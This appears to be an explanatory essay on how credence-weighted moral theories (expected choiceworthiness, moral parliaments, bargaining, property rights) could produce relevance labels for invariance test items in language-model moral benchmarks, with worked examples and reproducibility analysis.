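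One suggestion is that such a comparison can be true because the theories share a category of reasons, such as reasons to promote pleasure. MacAskill and colleagues prefer an analogy with mass. It seems possible for everything in the universe to have twice its actual mass, even though every object would still be heavier or lighter than the same things as before. Perhaps options likewise have absolute amounts of choiceworthiness, about which theories disagree. This would explain how a comparison could be true, but it doesn't give a test-maker anything to measure.

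They suggest spreading credence over versions of a theory with different amounts at stake and giving little to the implausible ones. This is hard because the label can depend on which theory's stakes are treated as uncertain, even when the odds on the exchange rate are the same. Suppose the test-maker thinks that k is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. If deontology's stakes are the uncertain ones, the average k is 0.505, and the promise is "relevant". But the test-maker could instead treat deontology's stakes as fixed, so that a point on the other two theories is worth either 1 or 100 deontological points. The average is then 50.5, which has the same effect as a k of about 0.02, so the promise is "irrelevant".

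Publishing the threshold is safer. At a k of 0.086, breaking the promise if deontology is true is less than half as bad as failing to help the stranger if consequentialism is true. Readers who find this comparison implausible can accept the label "relevant" without settling on an exact exchange rate.

### With two options, the stakes disappear

Many test items offer exactly two options. If a theory scores them a and b, with a higher than b, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is (a − b)/2. When the test-maker rescales each item to equal variance, the scores become +1 and −1, however large the gap was. An option's total is then the credence in the theories that favor it minus the credence in those that favor the other option. For the appointment with the promise, that is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for keeping it and −0.20 for helping.

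So MEC becomes a weighted vote. Equal range and the Borda rule have the same effect. The test-maker no longer has to worry about k, and an unlikely absolutist theory can no longer decide a two-option item by itself. But MEC also no longer takes the stakes into account. In the distance item, a credence of only 0.1 in Singer's view was enough to label distance "irrelevant" before rescaling. After rescaling, the view with 0.9 credence decides the item, so the agent may keep the money and the label becomes "relevant".

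### Adding an option that nobody would choose

With three options, the gaps count again, but so does the choice of options. Suppose the writer of the appointment item adds a third option, X, which is to lie to the friend about the reason for the absence. In both versions, consequentialism scores X at 5, deontology at −50 and virtue ethics at −20. No theory ranks it first. These are the totals with the promise:

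| Method | K and H only | With X added |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | K 6.6, H 3.4 | K 6.6, H 3.4, X −20.5 |
| Equal variance | K 0.20, H −0.20 | K 0.02, H 0.82, X −0.84 |
| Equal range | K 0.60, H 0.40 | K 0.60, H 0.92, X 0.20 |
| Borda | K 0.20, H −0.20 | K 0.40, H 0.80, X −1.20 |
| Fixed sum | K 0.66, H 0.34 | K 0.43, H 0.44, X 0.13 |

(For the fixed sum, deontology's and virtue ethics' scores are first raised until X scores 0.)

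Under every method that rescales the scores within the item, helping now ranks first despite the promise. Since helping also ranks first without the promise, the label changes from "relevant" to "irrelevant". Under equal variance, this happens because X scores extremely low on two of the theories, including deontology, which counts the lie heavily against it. That low score raises deontology's standard deviation from 5 to about 26, which shrinks the 10-point preference for keeping the promise from 2 standard deviations to 0.38. On consequentialism, X falls exactly between the other two options, so the preference for helping grows slightly, from 2 standard deviations to 2.45.

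Each theory's ranking of keeping the appointment and helping stays the same here, unlike in Sen's cake example, where removing the biggest piece changes which piece it is polite to take.

Like the weighted vote, the Borda rule can give a different result when one option is split into two. MacAskill and colleagues describe a trolley case in which a bystander can do nothing, flip a switch or push a man. With their example credences, flipping the switch gets the highest Borda score. But if flipping it to the left and flipping it to the right count as separate options, doing nothing scores highest. They solve this by giving each option a share of the whole space of options, so that the two ways of flipping the switch divide one share between them.

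This works for duplicates, but X is not a duplicate of anything. If we give X a very small share of the space and divide the rest equally between K and H, the label under equal variance still flips once X's share exceeds about 0.5%. Leicht suggests that a properly described choice contains exactly the options the agent is considering. But the agent in a test item is fictional, and the writer decides which options it considers.

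MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that an unchosen option can affect their method's result. In one case, Jason is choosing among three job applicants, and the Borda rule ranks applicant C highest. If applicant A becomes unavailable, the rule ranks B above C. They think this is tolerable but are not sure. Tactical voting, a common objection to such rules, is not a problem here because the rankings come from moral theories rather than from voters who could misreport their preferences.

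The problem is more serious for an answer key, because two test-makers could agree on the theories, scores and credences and still publish opposite labels if only one of them included lying as an option.

### Rescaling over a representative set

The alternative is to calculate each theory's standard deviation once, over a large set of cases, and use it for every item. Takeshita and colleagues attribute this version to Bogosian. If G is the "general set" of actions, the rescaled score is

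CW(x) / σ(G),

where σ(G) is the standard deviation of the theory's scores for the actions in G. Bogosian's reason is that a score should reflect whether an action is important or unimportant from the theory's point of view. Adding X to one item would then leave the comparison between K and H alone, and a theory could have more at stake in some items than in others. The exchange rates would also be the same in every choice, which is what MEC needs to escape Gustafsson's sequential argument.

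Takeshita and colleagues instead used only the actions under consideration in each choice, because representative actions are hard to select. If each pair of actions they showed to the philosophy students counted as a separate choice, their version of MEC with equal credences was a majority vote among three models.

MacAskill and colleagues also lean toward rescaling within each choice, partly because nobody knows where an option falls among all conceivable options. That is a strong objection to using every conceivable option, but a test-maker could use a list of a few hundred cases instead. The trouble is that the list affects the labels. Suppose the standard deviations over the list are 4 for consequentialism, 20 for deontology and 8 for virtue ethics. With the promise, the lead of keeping the appointment over helping is

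0.35 · 10/20 + 0.25 · 2/8 − 0.40 · 2/4 ≈ 0.04,

so the promise is "relevant". If the list contained more lies and betrayals that deontologists condemn but that do little harm, deontology's standard deviation might be 30 and the others about the same. The lead would then be about −0.02, and the promise would be "irrelevant".

The test's own items are the most convenient source for the list of cases, but then adding new items could change the labels on old ones. A list chosen by a panel with defenders of each theory would be more balanced, but the panelists could choose cases tactically. A deontologist who understood the formula would want cases in which little is at stake for deontology, because a smaller standard deviation gives the theory more influence in other cases.

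A random sample of dilemmas that people have faced seems the most defensible choice for a test of everyday moral judgment, as long as the test-maker draws it before writing any items. The sample would contain few murders and many broken promises. Recomputing the labels with a second sample would also be worthwhile, since a label that changes between samples is too unstable to justify failing a model.

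## Labeling by moral parliament

In a moral parliament, each theory gets seats in proportion to its credence, and its delegates decide which questions are worth contesting. With the running example's credences, a parliament of 100 has 40 consequentialists, 35 deontologists and 25 virtue ethicists. The method needs neither a common unit for the theories' scores nor a list of cases for rescaling them.

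Bostrom (2009) introduced the moral parliament in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, where he called it a metaphor and acknowledged that it was "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord (2021) later specified some of the rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

### How the parliament decides

A motion is a question with a list of options, such as what the agent in the appointment item should do. Each delegate has one vote on each motion. Before voting, the delegates can negotiate by promising votes on one motion in return for votes on another, proposing a new option, or agreeing to support a compromise. They vote believing that a lottery will settle the motion, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Under this rule, called *proportional-chances voting*, an option with 35 of the 100 votes would have a 35% chance of winning.

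In both Bostrom's version and Newberry and Ord's, the delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes always wins. If the delegates knew this, those representing a theory with 51 seats could ignore all the others. Because they expect a lottery, they have a reason to bargain even with a small minority, since every vote against their option lowers its chances. Actually holding the lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly anyone supports. Human legislators would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't.

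If the parliament votes only on the appointment item, and the item has only two options, the delegates have nothing to trade. The result is therefore the same as under the weighted vote, and the promise is labeled "relevant".

A third option gives the delegates something to bargain over. Suppose again that the agent can phone for help and arrive a little late, as the virtue ethicists prefer. The consequentialists (who favor staying) and the deontologists (who favor going straight to the appointment) each score their favorite option 10, phoning 8 and the other bloc's favorite 0. If everyone votes for their favorite, the consequentialists expect a score of 0.40 · 10 + 0.25 · 8 = 6 and the deontologists expect 0.35 · 10 + 0.25 · 8 = 5.5. Both blocs get 8 if they agree to vote for phoning, so they do, and phoning wins. Without the promise, staying wins, so the promise is "relevant", whereas under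 the weighted vote it was "irrelevant".

The parliament also limits fanaticism, since a theory with a credence of 0.01 has one seat in 100, however large its scores are. Its delegate can still win an occasional motion by giving up votes on other motions. In Bostrom's example, someone with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism would live mostly selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks.

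### Which compromises the delegates accept

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament finds compromises that MEC tends to miss. Suppose one theory has 70 seats and gives option A a score of 10, B 0 and C 6. The other has 30 seats and gives A 0, B 10 and C 6. If the delegates vote for their favorites, the larger bloc expects a score of 7 and the smaller one 3. If the smaller bloc instead moves all its votes to C and the larger bloc moves 30 of its 70, A has a 40% chance of winning and C a 60% chance. The blocs then expect 7.6 and 3.6, so both accept the deal, and C wins with 60 votes. If the scores share a unit, MEC would choose A over C, by 7 to 6.

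The larger bloc does worse because of its ignorance. If it had refused to bargain, it would have won the vote outright and got A, which it scores at 10, instead of an outcome it scores at 6.

Newberry and Ord also suggest that some parliaments could choose a compromise that MEC would never choose at any credences or exchange rate. Their own preferred rule seems unable to do this. Suppose C is worth only 4 to each theory. In any lottery between A and B, the two theories' expected scores add up to 10, but under C they add up to only 8. Moving votes to C therefore makes at least one bloc worse off, and delegates who maximize their expected score will not agree to it.

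It can be hard to predict what the delegates would do even in a simple case. In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing her dinner:

| Theory | Seats | Permissible dinners |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20 | Linguine or curry |

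Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This is doubtful if the dinner is the only motion. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the 40 delegates for human welfare prefer the linguine, as do the 30 for vertebrates. Only 10 delegates prefer the curry, and they have nothing to offer the others in return for their votes. If there were other motions on the agenda, they might trade votes to get the result they want. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example lacks the structure for a formal verdict, so two careful people could imagine the same debate and report different winners.

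### Trading votes on labels

Now suppose the delegates vote directly on relevance labels for a test with two items. In the first, a bystander can push a man to his death to stop a trolley, and the changed feature is whether the trolley would otherwise kill five people or only bruise them. The consequentialists would push to prevent the deaths but not the bruises, and the other two blocs would not push in either case. The second item is the misleading reply to a would-be murderer, and the changed feature is whether the reply is literally false, which matters only to the deontologists. These verdicts, like the earlier ones, are stipulated.

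| Changed feature | Separate votes | After a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the trolley would kill or bruise | Irrelevant, 60 to 40 | Relevant, 75 to 25 |
| Whether the reply is literally false | Irrelevant, 65 to 35 | Relevant, 75 to 25 |

In the trade, the consequentialists vote "relevant" on the false reply and the deontologists vote "relevant" on the trolley. Both blocs gain if each cares much more about the feature that matters on its own theory. Suppose each bloc values the right label at 5 on that feature and at 1 on the other. With separate votes, the consequentialists expect 0.40 · 5 + 0.65 · 1 = 2.65 from the supposed lottery, and the deontologists expect 0.35 · 5 + 0.60 · 1 = 2.35. With the trade, each bloc expects 0.75 · 5 + 0.25 · 1 = 4.

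If the test-maker drops the false reply from the test, the deontologists no longer have a reason to support the consequentialists, and the trolley label goes back to "irrelevant". The trolley's label therefore depends on which other items are in the test.

The trade may or may not improve the answer key. Suppose the virtue ethicists value each label at 1 and all these values share a unit. The credence-weighted value of the two labels is 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.25 · 2 = 1.25 without the trade and 0.75 · 5 = 3.75 with it. But if each trading bloc values the label on its own feature at 1.5, the trade lowers the total to about 1.13, and both blocs would still agree to it. The virtue ethicists bear the loss because they are left with two labels they think are wrong.

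The imaginary lottery at least makes the trade more stable. If the delegates knew that the most votes would win, the virtue ethicists could offer to support the deontologists on the false reply if the deontologists abandoned the consequentialists on the trolley. The deontologists would then get both labels they want. The consequentialists would get neither, so they would offer to join the virtue ethicists in voting "irrelevant" on both, which would make the original trade attractive again. Any two blocs have a majority, so the bloc left out of a deal could always try to break it up with a better offer. With the lottery, the virtue ethicists' offer gives the deontologists an expected value of only 0.60 · 5 + 0.60 · 1 = 3.6, so they would keep the trade, from which they expect 4. A similar offer would give the consequentialists 3.9, and they would refuse it too.

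A test-maker could rule out this trade by having the delegates vote on what the people in the cases should do, and deriving the labels from the results. To get their way on lying, the deontologists would then have to vote for pushing a man to his death, which they would refuse. They might still trade votes on milder cases.

Newberry and Ord recognize the underlying problem as a dilemma about how many choices the parliament should consider at once. If it considers them one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory, and its preferences can form a cycle, as the weighted vote's did. Considering every choice together avoids these problems, but then nobody can work out what the parliament would decide. They recommend using common sense about when to convene it. A test involves fewer choices than a life, so its maker could have the parliament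 consider every item together. But even 200 items with two possible labels each allow about 10⁶⁰ answer keys, and adding an item would mean renegotiating all the deals.

### Bargaining by formula

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the negotiation and the vote with a formula from economics. Let dₜ be the score that theory t would get if the bargaining failed. This set of scores is the *disagreement point*. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option x, or the lottery over options, that maximizes

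Π (CWₜ(x) − dₜ)^c(t), multiplied over all theories t,

considering only options that leave no theory below its disagreement score. Multiplying one theory's scores by a positive factor multiplies every product by the same amount, so the theories need no common unit. Splitting a theory into identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original credence.

The disagreement point is hard to choose because no real event corresponds to a breakdown of talks between moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including each theory's worst available score, the expected result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and what would happen if the agent did nothing.

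With two options and the worst scores as the disagreement point, the solution is a lottery whenever the theories disagree. For the appointment with the promise, let q be the probability of keeping it. The product is then proportional to

q^0.60 · (1 − q)^0.40,

which is highest when q is 0.60. Without the promise, the agent should help for certain. This is awkward for an invariance test, because a single answer from a model cannot match a 60% chance of keeping an appointment. It would also make nearly every contested feature "relevant", since a change in any theory's verdict usually shifts the lottery at least slightly.

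Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer a useful remedy for irrelevant options. The test-maker can calculate the disagreement point without any option that is worse than another on every theory, so that adding such an option changes nothing. In the appointment item, for example, this excludes lying to the friend, which is worse than helping on all three theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the same restriction works for equal variance, so a test-maker who uses MEC could adopt it too.

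They also give an example that closely resembles the trade over labels. Jenny can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, whose scores appear in that order:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
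| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, then under the formula she should toss a fair coin for each. If she treats them as one decision, she should let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which follows each theory on the choice that matters most according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a serious fault that the result depends on how she divides her decisions. They tentatively prefer a version of MEC, and MEC would choose the same pair either way if the scores share a unit.

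### Giving theories property

Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives each theory a share of the agent's resources instead of votes. On this view, a donor with 0.6 credence in a theory that favors global health and 0.4 in one that favors future generations should divide the donation 60 to 40. "My favorite theory" would give everything to global health, and MEC would usually give everything to one of the two causes.

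Lloyd imagines an owner for each theory who can spend that theory's share or trade it. Suppose two theories are equally probable, so each owner has 50 units of money now and 50 later. A unit spent on D, available only now, scores 10 under the first theory and 1 under the second. A unit spent on F, available only later, scores 1 under the first and 10 under the second. A unit spent on E, available at both times, scores 2 under each. If the owners act separately, each spends 50 units on the option their theory favors most and 50 on E, so the total under each theory is 10 · 50 + 2 · 100 + 1 · 50 = 750. If they agree to spend all the money on D now and on F later, the total under each theory is 1,100.

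Ownership determines the disagreement point, because an owner that makes no deal can still use its share. Lloyd also chooses among possible deals by how highly each owner ranks them, not by multiplying gains, so the method can include theories that don't evaluate gambles in the standard way. The bargaining covers the agent's whole sequence of choices, which avoids Jenny's problem but makes the method very hard to apply. Lloyd accepts that the method is complicated but replies that competing methods are too.

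When a choice cannot be divided, the owners hold lottery tickets for the right to make it. A test is easier to divide. If 20 items were contested, the consequentialists could label 8, the deontologists 7 and the virtue ethicists 5, with each group taking the items it considered most important. This is simpler than a parliament, but a reader would need to know which group had labeled each item to interpret a model's failure.

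### Theories competing in a trained agent

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested two voting schemes by training agents on trolley problems in small grid worlds. In one, which they call Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to use over an episode. The system multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. The theories compete without making deals, so Nash voting is not a form of Nash bargaining.

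In a single trolley problem, each theory learned to spend its whole budget, so the more probable theory won no matter how many people were on the track. When two trolley problems shared a budget, the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. If little was at stake in the first problem, the theories saved votes for the second. Adding the second problem changed how the agent handled the first, much as adding an item changed the trolley label.

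Nash voting was also bad at compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a choice between pushing a large man in front of the trolley, diverting it toward two people, and letting it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism favored pushing and deontology favored doing nothing, while diverting ranked second under both theories when the group was large enough. Apart from minor glitches, the agent diverted the trolley only when the theories had trained without knowing which rival they would face, and even then only sometimes. This ignorance encouraged compromise, as it does among Bostrom's deceived delegates.

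Their other scheme, a form of variance voting, responded to stakes and often chose the compromise. But adding a "doomsday" option that neither theory would choose changed many of its decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, while Nash voting's decisions stayed the same. Ecoffet and Lehman do not recommend one scheme over the other, and suggest that the best choice may depend on the theories and the setting.

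### The same seats under different rules

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, built an online tool that lets users seat delegates for various worldviews and choose a rule for dividing money among charitable projects. It modeled a parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two thirds of whom identified with utilitarianism, and had it consider nine hypothetical projects. The seats and the projects' scores were the same each time:

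| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| My favorite theory | Projects to reduce global catastrophic risks |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Money spread across cause areas |
| Nash bargaining | Money spread most widely |

These results show that agreeing on the credences can leave most of the decision open. They offer little guidance on where to donate, because the scores are rough estimates for invented projects. Multiplying the scale of one project by ten was enough to make it a favorite under both MEC and Nash bargaining. Rethink Priorities also warns that deontologists may not fit its scoring, since they might care more about what is permissible than about how much value a project creates. That would be a bigger problem for relevance labels, which often depend on permissions and prohibitions.

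Saying that a moral parliament chose the labels tells readers little unless the test-maker also specifies the voting rule, the agenda, how much each item matters under each theory, and which deals the delegates may make. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying a parliament may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

### Parliaments of language models

Language models could simulate the debate so that the test-maker doesn't have to imagine it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an automated moral parliament that would steer an AI system, with each theory given simulated delegates in proportion to the credence in it. Some recent experiments suggest possible problems with this approach.

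In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) had panels of six AI personas debate a medical dilemma, each with its own ethical framework or stakeholder's perspective. The second panel had a Kantian and a legal adviser in place of a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist. The new members drew attention to legal risk, public trust and moral injury, and all four remaining personas ended with different positions than in the first debate. In a parliament, theories can thus affect the outcome through what their delegates say as well as how they vote. However, Zohny ran only two debates, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs of a language model.

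Zohny writes in a post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute that the system stores every prompt, reply and vote so that anyone can replay a debate. If the system were used for labeling, a critic could use this record to find the trade that led to a feature being labeled "relevant", but the record would not show that a new debate among the same delegates would produce the same trade.

Discussion may also shift the delegates' views in one direction. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) had models rate how acceptable a decision was, either alone or after a group discussion aimed at consensus. Their ratings were more utilitarian after discussion. If this happened in a parliament, the consequentialists would have more influence than their 40 seats entitle them to.

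A lively transcript also doesn't prove that the delegates influenced one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated debates with a real deliberative poll held in 2017, and tested whether the agents changed their positions because of what others said or would have done so anyway. It found that an exchange can look like deliberation without the agents influencing one another. A test-maker could run a similar check by having the delegates vote again without reading each other's messages. If the labels were the same, the bargaining had no effect on them, and a weighted vote would have taken less computation.

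## Whether credence-weighted labels make usable test items

Whichever method a test-maker chooses, the result has to become something that a model can pass or fail. A usable item should meet five standards:

- It has a definite pass condition, so that anyone who sees the model's answers can score them.
- Its label is reproducible, meaning that another test-maker with the same theories and credences would arrive at the same one.
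- Its label is stable under reasonable changes to the credences and to the scale of the scores.
- It distinguishes models that judge well from models that judge badly.
- Together with the other items, it covers features that matter in practice, such as promises and family ties.

According to Shaw and colleagues' overview, existing moral benchmarks take their labels from moral theories, rules of common morality, or from questionnaires and crowds. None weights theories by credence, so the best available evidence on whether credence-weighted labels make usable test items comes from arithmetic and research on raters who disagree.

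### Pass conditions

When the label is "irrelevant", the model passes if its verdict stays the same. The label "relevant" is less clear, because a model can change its verdict and still give a wrong answer. For example, it could tell the agent to help the stranger despite the promise, and to keep the appointment when there was no promise. The second answer is wrong under all three theories. The test-maker should therefore publish the required verdict for each version as well as the label.

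The pass condition also has to allow for chance, since models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on 90% of runs, and the changed feature has no effect on its verdicts. If the tester runs each version once, the two verdicts will differ 18% of the time. Taking the majority verdict from three runs of each version lowers this to about 5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly used the most common of three verdicts on each original dilemma as their reference point.

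### Four ways to use a credence of 0.60

With the running example's credences, the credence that the promise is verdict-relevant is 0.60. A test-maker could turn this number into an item in at least four ways:

| Approach | What the test-maker publishes | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.5 | "Relevant" | Keep the appointment with the promise, help without it |
| Abstention band from 0.25 to 0.75 | Nothing, because 0.60 is inside the band | Nothing |
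| Graded label | 0.60 | Depends on the scoring rule |
| Separate labels | "Irrelevant" for consequentialism, "relevant" for deontology and virtue ethics | Match each theory's answer, for a separate score on each |

A cutoff is the simplest way to turn a credence into a label, but someone has to choose it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call the cutoff a "policy determination". They studied language models that rate other models' outputs for properties such as toxicity, where human raters often have good reasons to disagree. For relevance labels, the choice depends on how bad each kind of wrong label would be. The label also doesn't show how close the decision was. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, credences of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label.

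An abstention band leaves out the close calls, but these can be informative even without correct answers to score against. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MoralChoice scenarios, including 680 with no clearly better option, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. For these, the paper recorded only what the models chose. Most models were uncertain, but some had clear preferences, and several of the commercial ones largely agreed with each other.

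Giving each item a separate label for each theory leaves the weighting to the reader. Takeshita and colleagues point out that a question can have a correct answer relative to a theory even when people disagree about the moral question itself. Philosophy students checked outputs from the team's three single-theory models and judged 42 of 44 appropriate to the relevant theory. This is encouraging, but the examples were short sentences, not dilemmas.

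The three-item test covers a promise, a false reply to a would-be murderer and a donor's motives. A model that never changes its verdict scores 3 out of 3 on the consequentialist key and 1 out of 3 on each of the others. A model that changes its verdict only for the promise scores 2 out of 3 on every key. Readers can weight these scores by their own credences, but developers can advertise the score from whichever key makes their model look best.

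### What a graded label rewards

A graded label seems the most honest choice, because it publishes the uncertainty instead of rounding it off. But 0.60 is a credence in the claim that the promise matters, and not the rate at which a model should change its verdict. Suppose the tester runs the item many times, and the model changes its verdict in a share r of the runs. One common way to compare r with the label is squared error, where lower is better:

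(r − 0.60)².

A model that always changes its verdict scores 0.16, one that never does scores 0.36, and one that changes it in 60% of runs scores 0, the best possible score. Yet no theory on the list implies that the agent should keep the promise on some days and break it on others. A consistent deontologist and a consistent consequentialist would both score worse than a model that in effect picks a theory at random each time.

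The tester could instead ask the model how likely it is that the promise matters. A model that reports 0.60 would again get a perfect score, but only for matching the test-maker's credence. Squared error works for weather forecasts because we can check whether it rained, but we will never observe whether the promise mattered.

A different scoring rule avoids rewarding randomness. If the credence that the promise is relevant is 0.60, the expected share of runs in which the model responds correctly is

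0.60r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.40 + 0.20r.

A model that always changes its verdict now scores 0.60, one that never does scores 0.40, and one that changes it in 60% of runs scores 0.52. These scores equal the credence-weighted average of the model's scores under each theory. Contested items also count for less under this rule. The gap between always and never changing the verdict is 0.20 here, but it would be 0.96 for a feature with a credence of 0.98. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes a similar principle for classifiers, which penalizes a mistake more when human raters largely agree on the answer.

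### Labels made from people's disagreements

Researchers in language processing have used graded labels for years, usually to record the share of people who chose each answer. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from disagreement, used labels of this kind. In one of its tweet datasets, over 65% of the disagreement came from subjective judgment and less than 1% from sloppy work. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept they are applying.

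This is a good reason to keep the proportions when the question is how people would classify a tweet. It is less convincing for moral theories, which can disagree even when nothing is ambiguous. A deontologist and a consequentialist may understand the appointment case in the same way and still give different verdicts.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, made graded moral labels from 51,776 verdicts by Reddit users on 1,618 dilemmas, an average of 32 each. They asked each model for as many verdicts on a dilemma as people had given, then compared the shares that were "acceptable". The GPT models matched people best, with an average gap of 0.25. The gap was small when people largely agreed, but grew to about 0.34 when they were evenly split, where the models often gave the same verdict each time they were asked.

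If people who ask for advice should hear a range of views, as Russo and colleagues think, this is a shortcoming, but it does not show that the models judge badly. A thoughtful person who answered the same question 32 times would probably give the same verdict each time, which on an evenly split dilemma is as far from the label as possible. Russo and colleagues prompted models with sets of values sampled from people's explanations, which improved the match by 64.3%. This makes a model better at imitating a crowd, but on a relevance test it would be much like picking a theory at random.

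The scoring rule can also change which system looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five language models as judges of toxic comments. In one setting, Mistral Small scored best on squared error, even though it agreed with people on which comments to block about 90% less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. A model could likewise do well on graded relevance labels and badly on the same labels after rounding.

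Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, come closer to what a label-writer needs, because they keep the theories apart. They had several language models rate the moral acceptability of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1, separately under deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They then combined the models' ratings for each theory. If model m gives the rating aₘ, let f₁(aₘ) be how likely that rating is from that model when the case is acceptable, and f₀(aₘ) how likely it is when the case is not. With a prior probability π that the case is acceptable, the combined probability is

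γ = π · Π f₁(aₘ) / [π · Π f₁(aₘ) + (1 − π) · Π f₀(aₘ)],

where the products run over all the models. A model has more influence if its ratings separate the two kinds of case more sharply. A test-maker could calculate γ for both versions of an item and check whether it crosses a cutoff.

γ is the estimated probability that a case is acceptable, not a measure of how acceptable it is. GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, with standard deviations of about 0.13 and 0.14. If four models with this pattern each rate a case 0.60, and π is 0.5, then γ is about 0.96. Four moderate ratings produce near certainty because the formula treats them as independent evidence about a hidden yes-or-no answer. Language models that learned from much the same text are unlikely to give independent ratings.

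The method also needs some agreement between models to work. Among four Llama models that agreed poorly, adjusting one to match the consensus on utilitarianism lowered its agreement score from 43.1 to 39.1. Yuan and colleagues treat the consensus as a point of reference, not the truth, and consider it an advantage that their method does not create agreement where there is none. They also do not combine the theories. The combined ratings for deontology and utilitarianism had the weakest correlation of any pair, at 0.55, and a test-maker would need credences to settle this disagreement.

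### Would another test-maker get the same labels?

Every method depends on people to say what each theory implies, and people are not always consistent. Xu and Jurgens (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. They also warn that disagreement in a dataset may reflect confusion and fatigue as well as real differences in perspective.

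Occasional expert mistakes change the label more often when a feature is contested. Suppose a test-maker asks one expert on each theory whether the promise is verdict-relevant, and each expert has an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong answer for their theory. With the running example's credences and a cutoff of 0.5, the label is "relevant" if at least two experts say so. Mistakes then change the label about 17% of the time, and two test-makers who consulted different experts would agree on it only 72% of the time. For a feature that is irrelevant on all three theories, mistakes change the label 3% of the time, and the two test-makers would agree 95% of the time.

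Asking several experts on each theory would help and would also show where the disagreement comes from. If two deontologists disagree, the story may be unclear, or deontology may not settle the case. If the deontologists all give one answer and the consequentialists all give the other, the feature is probably contested. Letting experts answer that either label is defensible on their theory would also help. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item from a task with a "Maybe" option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings from a task without it.

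Labels for reason-relevance are probably harder to reproduce than labels for verdict-relevance. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each of 500 short cases from ETHICS. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88% of the time. For some cases, the annotators also chose which of ten principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, supported their verdict. On average, two annotators shared only 42% of the principles that either had chosen in the commonsense cases, and 27% in the deontology cases. This measure is strict, since if one annotator chooses "harm" and another chooses "harm" and "respect", they overlap by only 50%.

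In the commonsense cases, the leading language models overlapped with one another by 69%, while the overlap between people and all the models tested was 35%. A test-maker who replaced the annotators with leading models would therefore get more reproducible reasons, but not necessarily better ones.

### Changing the credences and the scale

Suppose a feature matters on two of three theories, as the promise does, and we draw the three credences at random, with every possible assignment equally likely. With a cutoff of 0.5, the label is "irrelevant" only if the third theory has more than half the credence. A given theory's credence is above t with probability (1 − t)², so the label is "irrelevant" in 25% of assignments and "relevant" in 75%. Under "my favorite theory", each of the three is equally likely to have the highest credence, so the label is "relevant" in two thirds of assignments.

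The last column of the table below gives the chance that two test-makers who drew their credences independently would publish opposite labels. The figures for MEC apply only to the promise example and its invented scores.

| Rule | "Relevant" | "Irrelevant" | Left out | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My favorite theory | 67% | 33% | 0% | 44% |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 38% |
| MEC, original scores | 92% | 8% | 0% | 15% |
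| MEC, deontology's scores divided by 10 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 44% |
| Abstention band from 0.25 to 0.75 | 44% | 6% | 50% | 5% |

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) looks stable with the original scores, but it loses that advantage when we shrink deontology's scale. The abstention band nearly eliminates opposite labels but excludes the item half the time.

People don't draw their credences at random, so suppose instead that the credences in consequentialism and deontology can each be up to 0.10 higher or lower than in the running example, with virtue ethics getting the rest. The cutoff and MEC with its original scores then label the promise "relevant" across this whole range. My Favorite Theory labels it "irrelevant" in about 62% of the range and "relevant" in the rest, because consequentialism's lead over deontology in the running example is only 0.05.

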